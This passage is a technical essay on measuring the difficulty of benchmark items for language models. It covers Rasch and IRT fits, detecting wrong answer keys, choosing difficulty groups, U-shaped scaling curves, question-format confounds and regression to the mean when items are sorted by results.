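The left side is the observed count and the right side is the count the Rasch model predicts. The right side falls as bⱼ rises, and it is the same function of bⱼ for every item because the same models attempted every item. An item with fewer solvers therefore always gets a higher difficulty, whichever models solved it. The same holds for success rates from repeated attempts, provided each model made the same number of attempts on every item.

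If every model has answered every item, a Rasch fit ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates. Kordi and colleagues could have formed the same difficulty groups by counting failures if each model had answered every item in the datasets it was tested on. In *RIDE*, failure rates and IRT difficulties had similar correlations with human ratings.

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use a known theorem to show that the Rasch model must hold if an AI model's total score contains all the information its answers give about its ability, and if answers to different items are independent once ability is fixed. Treating aggregate accuracy as a complete summary of ability therefore means assuming the Rasch model, under which the two rankings agree.

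A Rasch fit changes the distances between items compared with raw failure rates. If all the models had an ability of 0, failure rates of 50%, 60%, 90% and 99% would correspond to difficulties of 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 4.6. The step from 90% to 99% is about six times as long as the step from 50% to 60%, although it covers fewer percentage points. This matters when a researcher looks for gaps in difficulty or wants groups of equal width. The fit can't place items that every model solves or every model fails, because their estimated difficulties are infinite unless the researcher adds a prior assumption.

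### Missing cells and unequal discrimination

The two rankings can differ when some models were not run on every item. In this example, the abilities of six models are known from other items, and nobody ran the three weakest on item Q.

| Model | Ability | Item P | Item Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 | not run |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | not run |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | not run |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
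| 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Failure rate** | | **50%** | **33%** |
| **Rasch difficulty** | | **0** | **1.2** |

Q is the easier item by failure rate, but it has the higher difficulty in the Rasch fit, which accounts for the fact that only strong models tried it. If all six models had taken Q, its expected failure rate would have been about 64%. Gaps like this are likely when developers run expensive tests only on their best models.

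The rankings can also differ when discrimination varies between items, as it did by a factor of about ten within the safety benchmarks described earlier. Suppose the same six models take two more items. Item R has discrimination 2 and difficulty 1, and item S has discrimination 0.3 and difficulty 1.5. Both have an expected failure rate of about 60%, but the 2PL model ranks S as harder. The strongest model has a 98% chance of passing R and a 61% chance of passing S, while the weakest has almost no chance of passing R and a 21% chance of passing S. A single difficulty number cannot express that R is harder than S for weak models and easier for strong ones.

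If every model has a result on every item, the failure rate is enough to sort items into difficulty groups. Item response theory (IRT) is worth the extra work if some results are missing, if models were tested on different sets of items, or if it matters how far apart items are in difficulty. If discrimination varies a lot between items, a researcher can group them once by failure rate and once by IRT difficulty, then report how many items change groups.

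### Pass rates across model sizes

A single number also hides the shape of an item's curve. Suppose that four models of increasing size attempt three items many times, with these pass rates:

- Item 1: 10%, 30%, 70%, 90%
- Item 2: 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%
- Item 3: 70%, 40%, 20%, 70%

All three items have an average pass rate of 50%, so they have the same failure rate and the same Rasch difficulty. But only the first item's pass rate rises steadily with model size. Keeping each item's full list of pass rates, called a vector, preserves this difference and lets researchers cluster items with similar vectors. This requires many more model runs, and the vector depends on which models the researcher chose.

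BSDProbe, a method from September 2026, condenses such a vector into a short profile. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, put six models in order of their accuracy on a benchmark and collected 20 answers per item from each. For each item they fitted the closest curve that never falls from one model to the next, and computed four quantities:

- **Position** is where the fitted curve has made half of its total gain, on a scale from 0 (the weakest model) to 1 (the strongest).
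- **Width** is the distance between the points where the curve has made 25% and 75% of its gain.
- **Validity** is the size of the gain, reduced if the evidence for an improvement is weak or if the stronger models' answers are scattered.
- **Order consistency** is roughly the chance of seeing such large reversals if the true pass rates never fell from one model to the next.

For example, if the six models give 0, 2, 8, 18, 20 and 20 correct answers to an item, its position is 0.44 and its width is 0.24. The position measures difficulty only if the models cover the range of ability over which the item's success rate rises. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, 62% of items had completely flat fitted curves for the Qwen3 models, a family of open models from Alibaba.

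Hu and colleagues flag an item for human review when its order consistency is 0.05 or lower. With the Qwen3 models, they flagged 8% of items on MATH, 9% on GSM8K, 32% on MMLU and 56% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A flag doesn't prove that an item is faulty. A model that doesn't know an answer may choose the same letter in nearly all 20 attempts, so a lucky guess can look like reliable knowledge. This probably explains part of GPQA's high rate, since the two smallest models scored about 29% and 30% on it, close to the guessing level of 25%. The share of flagged items also depends on which models are used. On GSM8K, it ranged from 4% with the Qwen2.5 family to 28% with a mix of families.

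### Why faulty items collect in the hardest group

If the answer key is wrong, models that find the right answer get no credit. If the wording is ambiguous, a model may give a defensible answer that doesn't match the key. Both faults raise the failure rate, so faulty items tend to look hard.

Even a few items with wrong answer keys can make up much of the hardest group. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 items have wrong keys and that most models fail all 30, along with 70 sound items. The faulty items are then 3% of the benchmark but 30% of its hardest 100 items. As models improve, they solve more of the sound items, and the faulty share of the hardest group rises.

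One GSM8K question asks how many reports Vince staples between 8 a.m. and 11 p.m. if he staples 30 every 15 minutes. The answer is 1,800, but the answer key has 360 because its author counted three hours instead of 15. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the six Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, matched the key 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0 times out of 20. The three largest answered 1,800 every time. The item's overall pass rate was 23%, compared with these models' benchmark average of 89%, so a split by failure rate would put it among the hardest items. Its pass rate also drops to zero as the models get larger.

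In real benchmarks, the hardest items can be mostly ones with wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, studied 114 models on seven benchmarks, some with factual questions and others that ask which of several responses is best. GPT-5.4 combined the judgements of several strong models to decide which keys were wrong. Of the 100 items with the highest failure rates, excluding those GPT-5.4 labelled subjective, 80% had wrong keys.

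Software tests have similar problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 programming tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently. Useful Machines reports that OpenAI found material faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of these tasks (59.4%). Some tests rejected working solutions.

### Finding faulty items from the response matrix

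A wrong answer key can usually be detected from the response matrix, because models that do well on the rest of the benchmark do badly on that item. Under the Rasch model, results on any two items should be positively correlated across models, and so should an item's results and the total score. Truong and colleagues (2025) used low or negative correlations to choose items for expert review. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged items were faulty. On GSM8K, an earlier human review had found 88 invalid questions among 997, enough to fill most of the hardest tenth if they all ranked there. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score before the resulting revision and the second-highest after it.

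Land and Bikel looked for the trace with a four-parameter IRT model (4PL), which adds a ceiling d to the 3PL model:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

They fitted each item twice, first with d = 1, so that a strong enough model always matches the key, and then with d = 0, so that it never does. If the second curve fits better, the key is suspect. Of the 100 most suspect items, again leaving out subjective ones, 98% had wrong keys. A 2PL or 3PL fit has no d parameter, so it gives such an item an extreme difficulty or a low discrimination, which hides the problem. The method needs many models. Accuracy in the top 100 was still 97% with 57 models but fell to 85% with 15 and 71% with 7.

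In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) developed the signed isotonic R², a measure that does not assume a particular item curve. For each pair of items, they find the non-decreasing function of one that best predicts the other and calculate how much of the variance it explains. They make this number negative if the two items are negatively related. Each item's score is the average over all the pairs that include it.

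They compared it with other statistics on datasets where reviewers had already identified the bad items. The table shows the chance that each statistic ranks a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Statistic | High-school maths | GSM8K | MMLU (5 subjects) | Human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
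| Average correlation with other items | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2PL discrimination | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 2PL difficulty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The new measure is the best or close to the best everywhere, but on the AI benchmarks ordinary correlation does nearly as well. The human results come from only two small tests with few bad items. Bad items tend to be hard. On GSM8K, a bad item has a higher fitted difficulty than a good one about three times in four (last row). But this tendency is too weak to justify deleting the hardest items, which would remove many good ones and miss many bad ones.

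None of these statistics identifies the cause of a bad fit. Land and Bikel note that a sound item produces the same response pattern as an item with a wrong answer key if one of its wrong options attracts the stronger models. Deleting flagged items automatically would therefore remove some of the items that show larger models getting worse. People need to read the flagged items, and a careful study would plot the hard group both with and without the items they reject.

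### Choosing the groups and cut points

A researcher then has to decide how many groups to use and where to set the boundaries between them. Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset by difficulty and cut it into ten groups of equal size. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed cutoffs for a benchmark in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. An item with a definite right answer counts as very hard if 0 to 2 of their 14 models solve it, hard if 3 to 5 do, and so on in steps of three.

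The table compares the two approaches on an invented benchmark of 1,000 items whose difficulties follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5.

| Group | Equal-sized: items | Equal-sized: difficulty | Fixed cuts: items | Fixed cuts: difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 200 | below −1.26 | 115 | below −1.8 |
| Easy | 200 | −1.26 to −0.38 | 230 | −1.8 to −0.6 |
| Medium | 200 | −0.38 to 0.38 | 310 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
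| Hard | 200 | 0.38 to 1.26 | 230 | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| Hardest | 200 | above 1.26 | 115 | above 1.8 |

Splitting items into equal-sized groups by difficulty avoids very small groups, whose curves are noisy. But the boundaries then depend on which items are in the benchmark, and the hardest group covers a wide range of difficulty, which smooths out any sharp rise within it. Fixed cutoffs on a common difficulty scale mean the same thing on every benchmark, though some groups may have very few items.

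Difficulty cuts based on how many models answer correctly also shift when the set of models changes, and they can misplace items on which every model guesses. If 14 models guess independently on a four-option question, an average of 3.5 will answer correctly. The question then has only a 28% chance of falling in Li and colleagues' hardest level and a 61% chance of falling in the next one.

Equal-sized groups work poorly when many items have the same measured difficulty. On Pall's benchmark, five equal groups would have about 81 items each, but 143 items have a failure rate of zero. Those items would fill the easiest group and most of the next, so the boundary between the two would be arbitrary.

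The number of groups also depends on how precisely the difficulties are known. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of an item's difficulty is approximately

1 / √[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₘ(1 − pₘ)]

where pᵢ is model i's chance of solving the item. If the terms average 0.15, the standard error is 0.75 with 12 models, 0.41 with 40 and 0.08 with 1,000. Groups much narrower than this mostly sort items by chance. The following procedure takes these points into account:

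1. Choose the difficulty measure before plotting any curves. Use external labels or the results of other models if possible, because grouping items by the same results that are then plotted can create a pattern.
2. Have people review the most suspicious items, and keep a list of those they reject.
3. Put items that every model solves, and items that none solves, in groups of their own.
4. Set an upper limit on the number of groups. A reasonable rule is at least 100 items per group, which keeps the standard error of a model's accuracy at 5 percentage points or less, and a width of at least two standard errors of difficulty.
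5. Use equal-sized groups to study a single benchmark, and fixed cuts on a common scale to compare benchmarks or follow one over time.
6. Check the groups on models that played no part in forming them. Kordi and colleagues did this with the Qwen3 family, whose accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest.
7. Repeat the analysis with one group more, one group fewer and slightly shifted cuts. If a jump appears under only one choice of cuts, the choice probably created it.

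With difficulties estimated from 40 models, step 4 requires groups at least 0.82 units wide for the invented benchmark. When five groups have equal numbers of items, the middle one is only 0.76 wide, so the researcher should use four such groups, because the middle two are then each about 1.0 wide. The five groups with fixed cuts pass both tests, since the smallest has 115 items and the inner ones are 1.2 wide.

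## Splitting benchmarks that show a jump: the U-shape and inverted-U results

Wu and Lo looked for the cancellation shown earlier with invented numbers in real data. They took benchmarks on which average accuracy stays flat and then jumps, grouped the questions by difficulty, and plotted accuracy separately for each group. Over part of the flat stretch, larger models did better on some questions and worse on others.

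### Models, compute and score

The study covers 56 open models from 19 families, among them Pythia, OPT, BLOOM, Llama, Falcon and Qwen. Its horizontal axis is log compute,

M = log₁₀(training FLOPs / 10²¹)

so a model at M = 0 used 10²¹ FLOPs, and each further unit means ten times as much. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Pythia-70m has 70 million parameters and saw 300 billion tokens, which gives 1.26 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and M = −0.90. Wu and Lo put the emergence threshold at M = 1.5 for MMLU (about 3 × 10²² FLOPs), 1.8 for an arithmetic test (6 × 10²²) and 2.3 for Persian-QA, a set of questions in Persian (2 × 10²³).

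Instead of accuracy they used a continuous measure, the Target-Conditioned (TC) Brier score. Let p be the probability the model gives to the correct option, rescaled so that the listed options add up to 1. Then

TC Brier score = −(1 − p)²

and the score of a group is the mean over its questions. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options gets −0.56.

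Two MMLU questions from the appendix illustrate this. One asks what people make from cacao seeds (chocolate), and the other asks how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still score 80% (seven).

| Model | M | p(chocolate) | Score | p(seven) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | −0.90 | 0.37 | −0.40 | 0.17 | −0.69 |
| Pythia-160m | −0.54 | 0.71 | −0.08 | 0.04 | −0.92 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.40 | 0.32 | −0.46 | 0.08 | −0.85 |

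(The appendix labels the last model Pythia-1b, but 0.40 is the log compute of the version with 1.4 billion parameters.) Across these three models, the curve is an inverted U for the chocolate question and a U for the algebra question. Accuracy would not reveal the U-shape on the algebra question, because all three models prefer a wrong answer.

### Ten groups and their curves

To measure a question's difficulty, Wu and Lo averaged its TC Brier score over the models below the emergence threshold. They ranked the questions by this average and split them into ten equal groups, from level 1 (easiest) to level 10 (hardest). MMLU has 14,042 questions, so each group has about 1,404. Only the models below the threshold affect the sorting, but they also supply the left-hand part of every curve, which could create a selection effect.

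On MMLU, arithmetic and Persian-QA, scores in the easy groups rise with compute, then fall, then rise again. Scores in the hard groups fall and then rise. While the two trends move in opposite directions, they roughly cancel and the average stays flat. The average rises sharply once the easy groups turn upward for the second time, because scores in nearly all groups are then improving. Wu and Lo forecast this jump from the group curves with a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich.

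The appendix adds three BIG-Bench tasks: Hindu knowledge, conceptual combinations and analogical similarity. One sentence there reverses the shapes for the first two, with a U for easy questions and an inverted U for hard ones. This is probably a slip, because the next sentence says that analogical similarity "also" has a U-shape on hard questions and an inverted U on easy ones, which makes sense only if the first two tasks follow the same pattern.

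Analogical similarity fits the account less well than the other tasks. Its U-shape is very mild. Scores in the easiest group do not turn upward before the threshold, while scores in the next two groups do so long before it, so no common turning point explains the timing of the jump. Overall accuracy also declines slightly with scale.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats the study as a challenge to the idea that emergent abilities come purely from scale. That is a stronger claim than the curves support. They all have compute on the horizontal axis, and every group of questions eventually improves as compute grows. The study is about which questions improve at which scale, and this can explain a flat average without reducing the role of scale.

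### How much depends on the score

Wu and Lo repeated the analysis with the unconditioned score, which uses the model's probabilities without rescaling them to the listed options. Rescaling hides cases where a model gives every listed answer a tiny probability because it assigns most of the probability to other text.

| Dataset | Jump in accuracy | Jump in TC Brier score | Jump in unconditioned score |
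|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | yes | yes | yes |
| Arithmetic | yes | yes | no |
| Persian-QA | yes | no, already smooth | no |

On Persian-QA, switching from accuracy to a continuous score removes most of the jump before the questions are split by difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues described this effect, which leaves little of the jump to be explained by difficulty groups. The TC Brier score also correlates less strongly with accuracy across models on Persian-QA (0.88) than on MMLU (0.99) or arithmetic (1.00).

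With the unconditioned score, the declines in the arithmetic and Persian-QA groups also disappear. Wu and Lo reply that this score cannot distinguish a model that is guessing from one that ranks a wrong answer above the correct one, since both give the correct answer a probability near zero. In a made-up example, a small model gives each of four answers a probability of 0.001, while a larger model gives the correct answer 0.002 and the three wrong ones 0.038 in total. The correct answer is now twice as likely, so the unconditioned score rises slightly, from −0.998 to −0.996. But the correct answer's share of the probability given to the four options drops from 25% to 5%, so the TC Brier score falls from −0.56 to −0.90.

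The larger model is worse at choosing among the four answers, which is what the benchmark tests, but it is no less likely to write the correct one. "Inverse scaling" here therefore does not mean that the model lost knowledge. Wu and Lo still had a reason to prefer the conditioned score, because the unconditioned score correlates less strongly with accuracy (0.93 on arithmetic and only 0.60 on Persian-QA).

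Plain accuracy also gives a mixed result. When the researchers plotted it for each difficulty group, the hard groups showed no clear U-shape, partly because accuracy can't fall below zero. If small models already choose a wrong option on a hard question, their accuracy on it can't drop further, even if the probability they give the correct option does. The U-shape on hard questions therefore appears in the models' answer probabilities, on questions they mostly got wrong.

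As controls, Wu and Lo ran the same analysis on three tasks whose scores improve steadily with scale: ARC, HellaSwag (a test of commonsense sentence completion) and abstract narrative understanding. Most difficulty groups also improved steadily, though the easiest and hardest groups on ARC and HellaSwag were flat. None of the three tasks had the paired U and inverted U. This supports their account, because sorting questions by the results of weak models evidently does not produce the pattern on every dataset. They suggest that models learn these kinds of question gradually and do not forget them, but this mostly restates the difference without explaining it.

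### Why would a larger model do worse?

For the easy groups, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a pattern in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. In the standard case, the error peaks when the model has just enough capacity to fit its training data exactly, including the noise. Language models of this kind are far from that point. Developers trained every Pythia model on 300 billion tokens, which is 25 tokens per parameter for the largest model and about 4,300 for the smallest. The curves have a similar shape, but the study doesn't show that the same mechanism produces them. Double descent also doesn't explain why performance on hard questions moves in the opposite direction at the same scale.

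The tempting wrong option mentioned earlier, called a distractor, explains the results for the hard groups. Small models pick answers at random, medium-sized models have learned just enough to pick the distractor, and large models have learned enough to reject it.

Negation is a clear example. Suppose a question asks which of two animals is not a fish, a trout or a dolphin. A model that answers at random is right half the time. A better model can identify the fish in 80% of such questions but ignores the word "not", so it answers "trout", and its improvement at identifying fish lowers its score to 20%. A model that also handles the negation scores 80% or more.

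There is some evidence for this order of learning. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when, during training, a language model became able to retrieve facts in different question formats. The ability emerged at 99,000 steps for ordinary multiple choice and only at 868,000 for negated multiple choice. These results don't establish that the model's score on negated questions dipped below chance in between, which would produce the U-shape.

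Negation accounts for only some of the questions, but partly correct options can have the same effect. One hard MMLU question asks which features all fresh impact craters have. The correct answer is ejecta and raised rims, and one wrong option is ejecta alone. Pythia-70m gave that wrong option a probability of 0.48, Pythia-160m gave it 0.82, and the third model gave it 0.36. Their probabilities for the correct answer were 0.17, 0.02 and 0.14, respectively.

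Another of the six hard questions printed in the appendix may have a wrong answer key. A company expects to sell 30,000 units in the first quarter, wants 12,000 left at the end and starts with 9,000, so it must produce 33,000. The probability of the 33,000 option fell from 0.44 to 0.28 to 0.25, which is not a U-shape. Of the four options, only 36,000 has the U-shaped score that the table is meant to illustrate. Either the key is wrong or the question does not belong in the table, and one would expect to find faulty keys in the hardest group.

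### Guesses that grow bolder and then more cautious

The results may also arise because the models differ in how much probability they concentrate on one option, which would explain them without double descent or distractors. Across the six easy and six hard questions printed, the average probability of each model's most probable option is 0.44 for Pythia-70m, 0.57 for Pythia-160m and 0.33 for the third and largest model, which is close to the 0.25 of an even spread.

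Changes in confidence alone can produce both shapes. Suppose three models have no information about the correct answers. On each question, all three give the highest probability to the same option and split the rest evenly among the others. That top option is correct on a quarter of the questions.

| Probability of favourite | Score where favourite is right | Score where favourite is wrong | Average score |
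|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | −0.31 | −0.66 | −0.57 |
| 0.57 | −0.18 | −0.73 | −0.60 |
| 0.33 | −0.45 | −0.60 | −0.56 |

The second column rises and then falls, the third falls and then rises, and the average hardly changes. If a researcher sorted these questions by the models' mean scores, questions with scores raised by chance would land in the easy groups, and those with scores lowered by chance would land in the hard groups. Accuracy would be the same for every model, which fits Wu and Lo's finding that the U-shape did not appear when they used accuracy on the hard groups.

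Twelve illustrative questions can't establish that this happened across MMLU, and real models don't always make the same guesses. The explanation also applies only up to the threshold, since changes in confidence alone can't improve performance on the easy and hard groups at the same time. A researcher could easily test it by plotting the average probability of each model's most likely option against compute, or by adjusting each model's probabilities so that all models are equally confident and checking whether the shapes remain.

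Chance in training may also explain some U-shapes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined small models trained repeatedly with different random starting points. On a counting task, mean accuracy followed a U-shape as the models got wider. Accuracy among the successful runs, those that reached at least 50%, rose steadily, but the share of runs that succeeded dipped. For example, if successful runs score 80%, 85% and 90% at three widths, failed runs score 10%, and the share of successful runs goes from 50% to 30% to 60%, the mean goes from 45% to about 33% to 58%. Developers of large models rarely train the same model many times, and with one run per model, readers can't tell whether a decline is typical or comes from a few unlucky runs.

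### A precedent from image recognition

Before Wu and Lo's study, researchers had seen better models do worse on individual test items. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) plotted image classifiers' accuracy on each picture against their accuracy on the whole test set. They averaged over training runs, so each curve shows the chance that a classifier with a given overall accuracy gets a particular picture right.

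They sorted pictures into four types. Even poor classifiers get the easy pictures right, and even good classifiers get the hard ones wrong. On "compatible" pictures, accuracy follows overall accuracy. On non-monotone pictures, accuracy falls noticeably over some range as overall accuracy rises. Some, but not all, of the non-monotone pictures have wrong or ambiguous labels. For example, weak classifiers label one picture of corn cobs as a honeycomb. Somewhat better classifiers rule out a honeycomb but don't yet identify corn with confidence, so their predictions are less certain than those of the weak ones.

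To show that bad labels were not the only cause, Kaplun and colleagues built a test set from such pictures. They kept only pictures that a strong separate model, CLIP, labelled correctly, and took the 100 most non-monotone from each of ten classes. As classifiers improved from 60% to 80% on the standard CIFAR-10 test, their accuracy on the new set fell by about 20 points. The pictures had been chosen using one network design, ResNet-18, but the decline also appeared with another, DenseNet-121, so it wasn't just noise in the results used for selection.

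They also proved that such declines cannot occur under a simple theory in which every classifier has a skill and every picture a difficulty, much as they cannot under the Rasch model. So there is good evidence that the declines can be real, but the same paper gives a reason for caution about language models. Classifiers pretrained on a larger dataset had almost no non-monotone pictures, and they improved on the new test set as they improved on CIFAR-10. All the language models in Wu and Lo's study are pretrained. The comparison is loose, because those classifiers were then trained further on the task itself, whereas Wu and Lo's models saw only a few examples in the prompt. Still, it suggests that declines may depend on how well a model has been prepared for the task.

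### Had the models learned the subject or the format?

Each MMLU question lists four lettered options, and the model answers with a letter. It has to identify the correct answer and also match it to its letter, an ability that *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) calls "symbol binding". The alternative is cloze scoring, which doesn't use letters. As *Models Know Models Best* (2026) describes it, the evaluator gives the model only the question, computes how likely each answer is as a continuation, and picks the most likely one.

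Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that practice with the test format accounts for much of what looks like progress. By practice they mean training on similar tasks, such as question-and-answer data in the pretraining mix, and not on the test questions themselves. They evaluated 56 base models (a different set from Wu and Lo's) and fitted

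accuracy = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

C is training compute, cₑ the emergence threshold and r the guessing level. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices, and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Then they fine-tuned every model on the same task data (about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K). The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both benchmarks. On MMLU, it also nearly vanished without fine-tuning when they switched to cloze scoring, so the newer models were better at answering lettered questions but did not have noticeably more knowledge.

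Fine-tuning also moved the jump. The next table shows MMLU results for only the older models, at several stages of fine-tuning. The last column gives the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line in log compute explains.

| Practice questions | Emergence threshold (FLOPs) | M | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.11 | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.75 | 0.80 |
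| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | −0.25 | 0.95 |

The threshold fell by a factor of more than 20. The 64,000 questions amount to roughly 20 million tokens, less than 0.01% of what a Pythia model saw in pretraining, which is too little to teach 57 subjects. The small models must already have had most of the knowledge, but they couldn't express it as an answer letter.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found the jump on MMLU when they used the Brier score, consistent with Wu and Lo's results. All-or-nothing scoring therefore does not explain the jump, though the question format explains much of it.

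This affects how to read the ten MMLU curves, because many of the models below M = 1.5 probably could not use the answer letters properly. Their scores on single questions would reflect preferences for certain letters as well as knowledge, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that smaller models have a particularly strong bias toward A. Grouping questions by these models' scores can therefore partly group them by the position of the correct answer. Among the questions printed in Wu and Lo's appendix, the correct option is C for four of the six easy ones and none of the six hard ones. Twelve questions are far too few to settle anything, but one could test for this effect by shuffling the options, rerunning the models and checking whether questions stay in their groups.

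Question format also affects the controls, ARC and HellaSwag, which served as examples of smooth scaling. Evaluators normally score both by the cloze method, which is the default in the public evaluation software that Wu and Lo and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used. If Wu and Lo kept that setting, their comparison of MMLU with these two tasks is also a comparison of two formats. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote ARC and HellaSwag as lettered questions, newer models gained an advantage of 12 and 11 points, respectively, that was absent or tiny under cloze scoring. Sharp jumps also appeared, and they remained under the Brier score.

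The format explanation does not cover every task. On the hard arithmetic and Persian-QA questions, the models assigned the listed answers a combined probability close to zero. That would be odd if the answers were the letters A to D, since the examples in the prompt would have shown the model that a letter comes next. The evaluation probably scored the text of the answers instead, in which case trouble with letters can't be the cause of those curves. Distractors remain a reasonable explanation for arithmetic, where a wrong option may differ from the right one by a single digit.

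### One compute axis for nineteen families

A scaling curve drawn through many model families also includes different families at its low and high ends. The largest Pythia model (12 billion parameters) has M = 1.33, so the whole family lies below the MMLU threshold of 1.5. The Qwen 1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters lie above it, between 1.76 and 2.53, and their developers included instruction data in pretraining. A rise between the two regions therefore reflects both more compute and more practice with the format. Every Pythia model was at chance on MMLU before fine-tuning, and Qwen 1.5 looked far superior, but the two families followed nearly the same line after equal fine-tuning.

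The average can also dip when no model family's score does, if the families in the sample change from one level of compute to the next. Suppose one family scores 30%, 34%, 38% and 42% at four levels of compute, and another, trained mostly on program code, scores 24%, 28%, 32% and 36%. If the sample has only the first family at level 1, only the second at level 2, both at level 3 and only the first at level 4, the averages are 30%, 28%, 35% and 42%. Both families improve by 4 points at every step, but the average falls by 2 points and then rises by 7 at each of the next two steps. Wu and Lo's sample includes CodeGen, a family for writing programs, and XGLM, a multilingual one, alongside families trained mainly on English text.

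A weaker family lowers performance on easy and hard questions together, so a change in the mix of families does not by itself produce opposite trends. The newer models also do not create the jump on MMLU, since the threshold of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs comes from older models alone. Developers trained every Pythia model on the same data in the same order, and the Pythia examples show that performance on individual questions can move in opposite directions within a family. But Wu and Lo chose those questions to illustrate the pattern, and the examples cover only three models.

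Researchers could easily collect data to test the competing explanations. If the U and inverted U come from distractors and other question features, they should remain when researchers plot the ten curves for a single model family, shuffle the answer options or give every model the same practice with the format. If they come from letter preferences, changing confidence or the mix of model families, they should weaken or vanish, and the easy and hard MMLU groups should rise together from about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, where the average begins to rise after fine-tuning.

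## Checking whether the split itself created the pattern

Researchers who sort items by models' results and then plot those same results use the data twice. Some items land in the hard group because they are hard, and others because the models were unlucky on them. The bad luck doesn't carry over to new models, so the group's score goes up when new models take the test. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and on a scaling curve for hard items it can look like a jump.

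### Forty models that only guess

Suppose forty models guess independently on a long test of four-option questions. Every model has a 25% chance on every item, so all the items are equally hard. On average 10 of the 40 models solve an item, but luck typically moves that number by 2 or 3 in either direction. A researcher ranks the items by how many models solved them and divides the ranking into ten equal groups. The models score about 13% on the group with the fewest correct answers and about 37% on the group with the most. A new set of models that also guess would score about 25% on both groups.

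If the chart places the new models to the right of the old ones, the score on the hard items nearly doubles and the score on the easy items falls by a third, even though the new models are no more capable than the old ones. The distortion is larger when the items are sorted using results from fewer models.

| Models used for sorting | Worst tenth of items | Best tenth of items | New models, either group |
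|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6% | 48% | 25% |
| 40 | 13% | 37% | 25% |
| 160 | 19% | 31% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 27% | 25% |

The average over all items stays at 25%, because bad luck in some groups balances good luck in others. Sorting therefore can't create a jump in the aggregate score, but it can misrepresent where a real one occurred. Suppose the new models improve to 35% on every item. The hard group then gains about 22 points and the easy group loses about 2, even though every item gained 10. A reader of that chart would conclude that all the progress was on hard items.

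Real items differ in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller. Let ρ be the correlation between two models' results across items, averaged over pairs of models, and let M be the number of models that do the sorting. When new models of the same ability take the test, the share of a group's distance from the average that remains is roughly

Mρ / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

For pure guessing, ρ is 0, so none of the distance remains. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between pairs of four recent models on multiple-choice questions. At ρ = 0.45, 71% of the distance remains with three sorting models and 97% with forty, so regression to the mean would hardly matter in a large study of such models.

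The distortion is large for models that are barely above chance. Suppose forty models average 40% and ρ is only 0.04. The models used to sort the items would score about 18% on the hardest tenth, while new, equally able models would score about 26%, a false gain of 8 points. The flat stretch before an apparent jump consists of models like these, so the distortion is greatest in the part of the curve that the split is supposed to explain.

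The same effect inflates the top scores on leaderboards, where people sort models instead of items. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on one half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, using 200 random splits per benchmark. The error in the first-ranked model's score averaged 2.38 percentage points. Their correction draws many smaller samples of tasks, re-ranks the models in each, and measures how far the winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full set. It reduced the error to 0.73 points.

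Sorting items is riskier than sorting models, because a benchmark usually has more items than a study has models. On a test of 500 tasks, luck shifts the score of a model with 79% accuracy by about 1.8 points. If forty models guess on an item, luck shifts its pass rate by about 7 points.

### Adding changes in confidence

The guessing example produces flat group curves with a sudden step where the new models begin. It does not produce a U or an inverted U, but those shapes can appear if confidence also varies with model size, as in the earlier example of three uninformed models with shared guesses.

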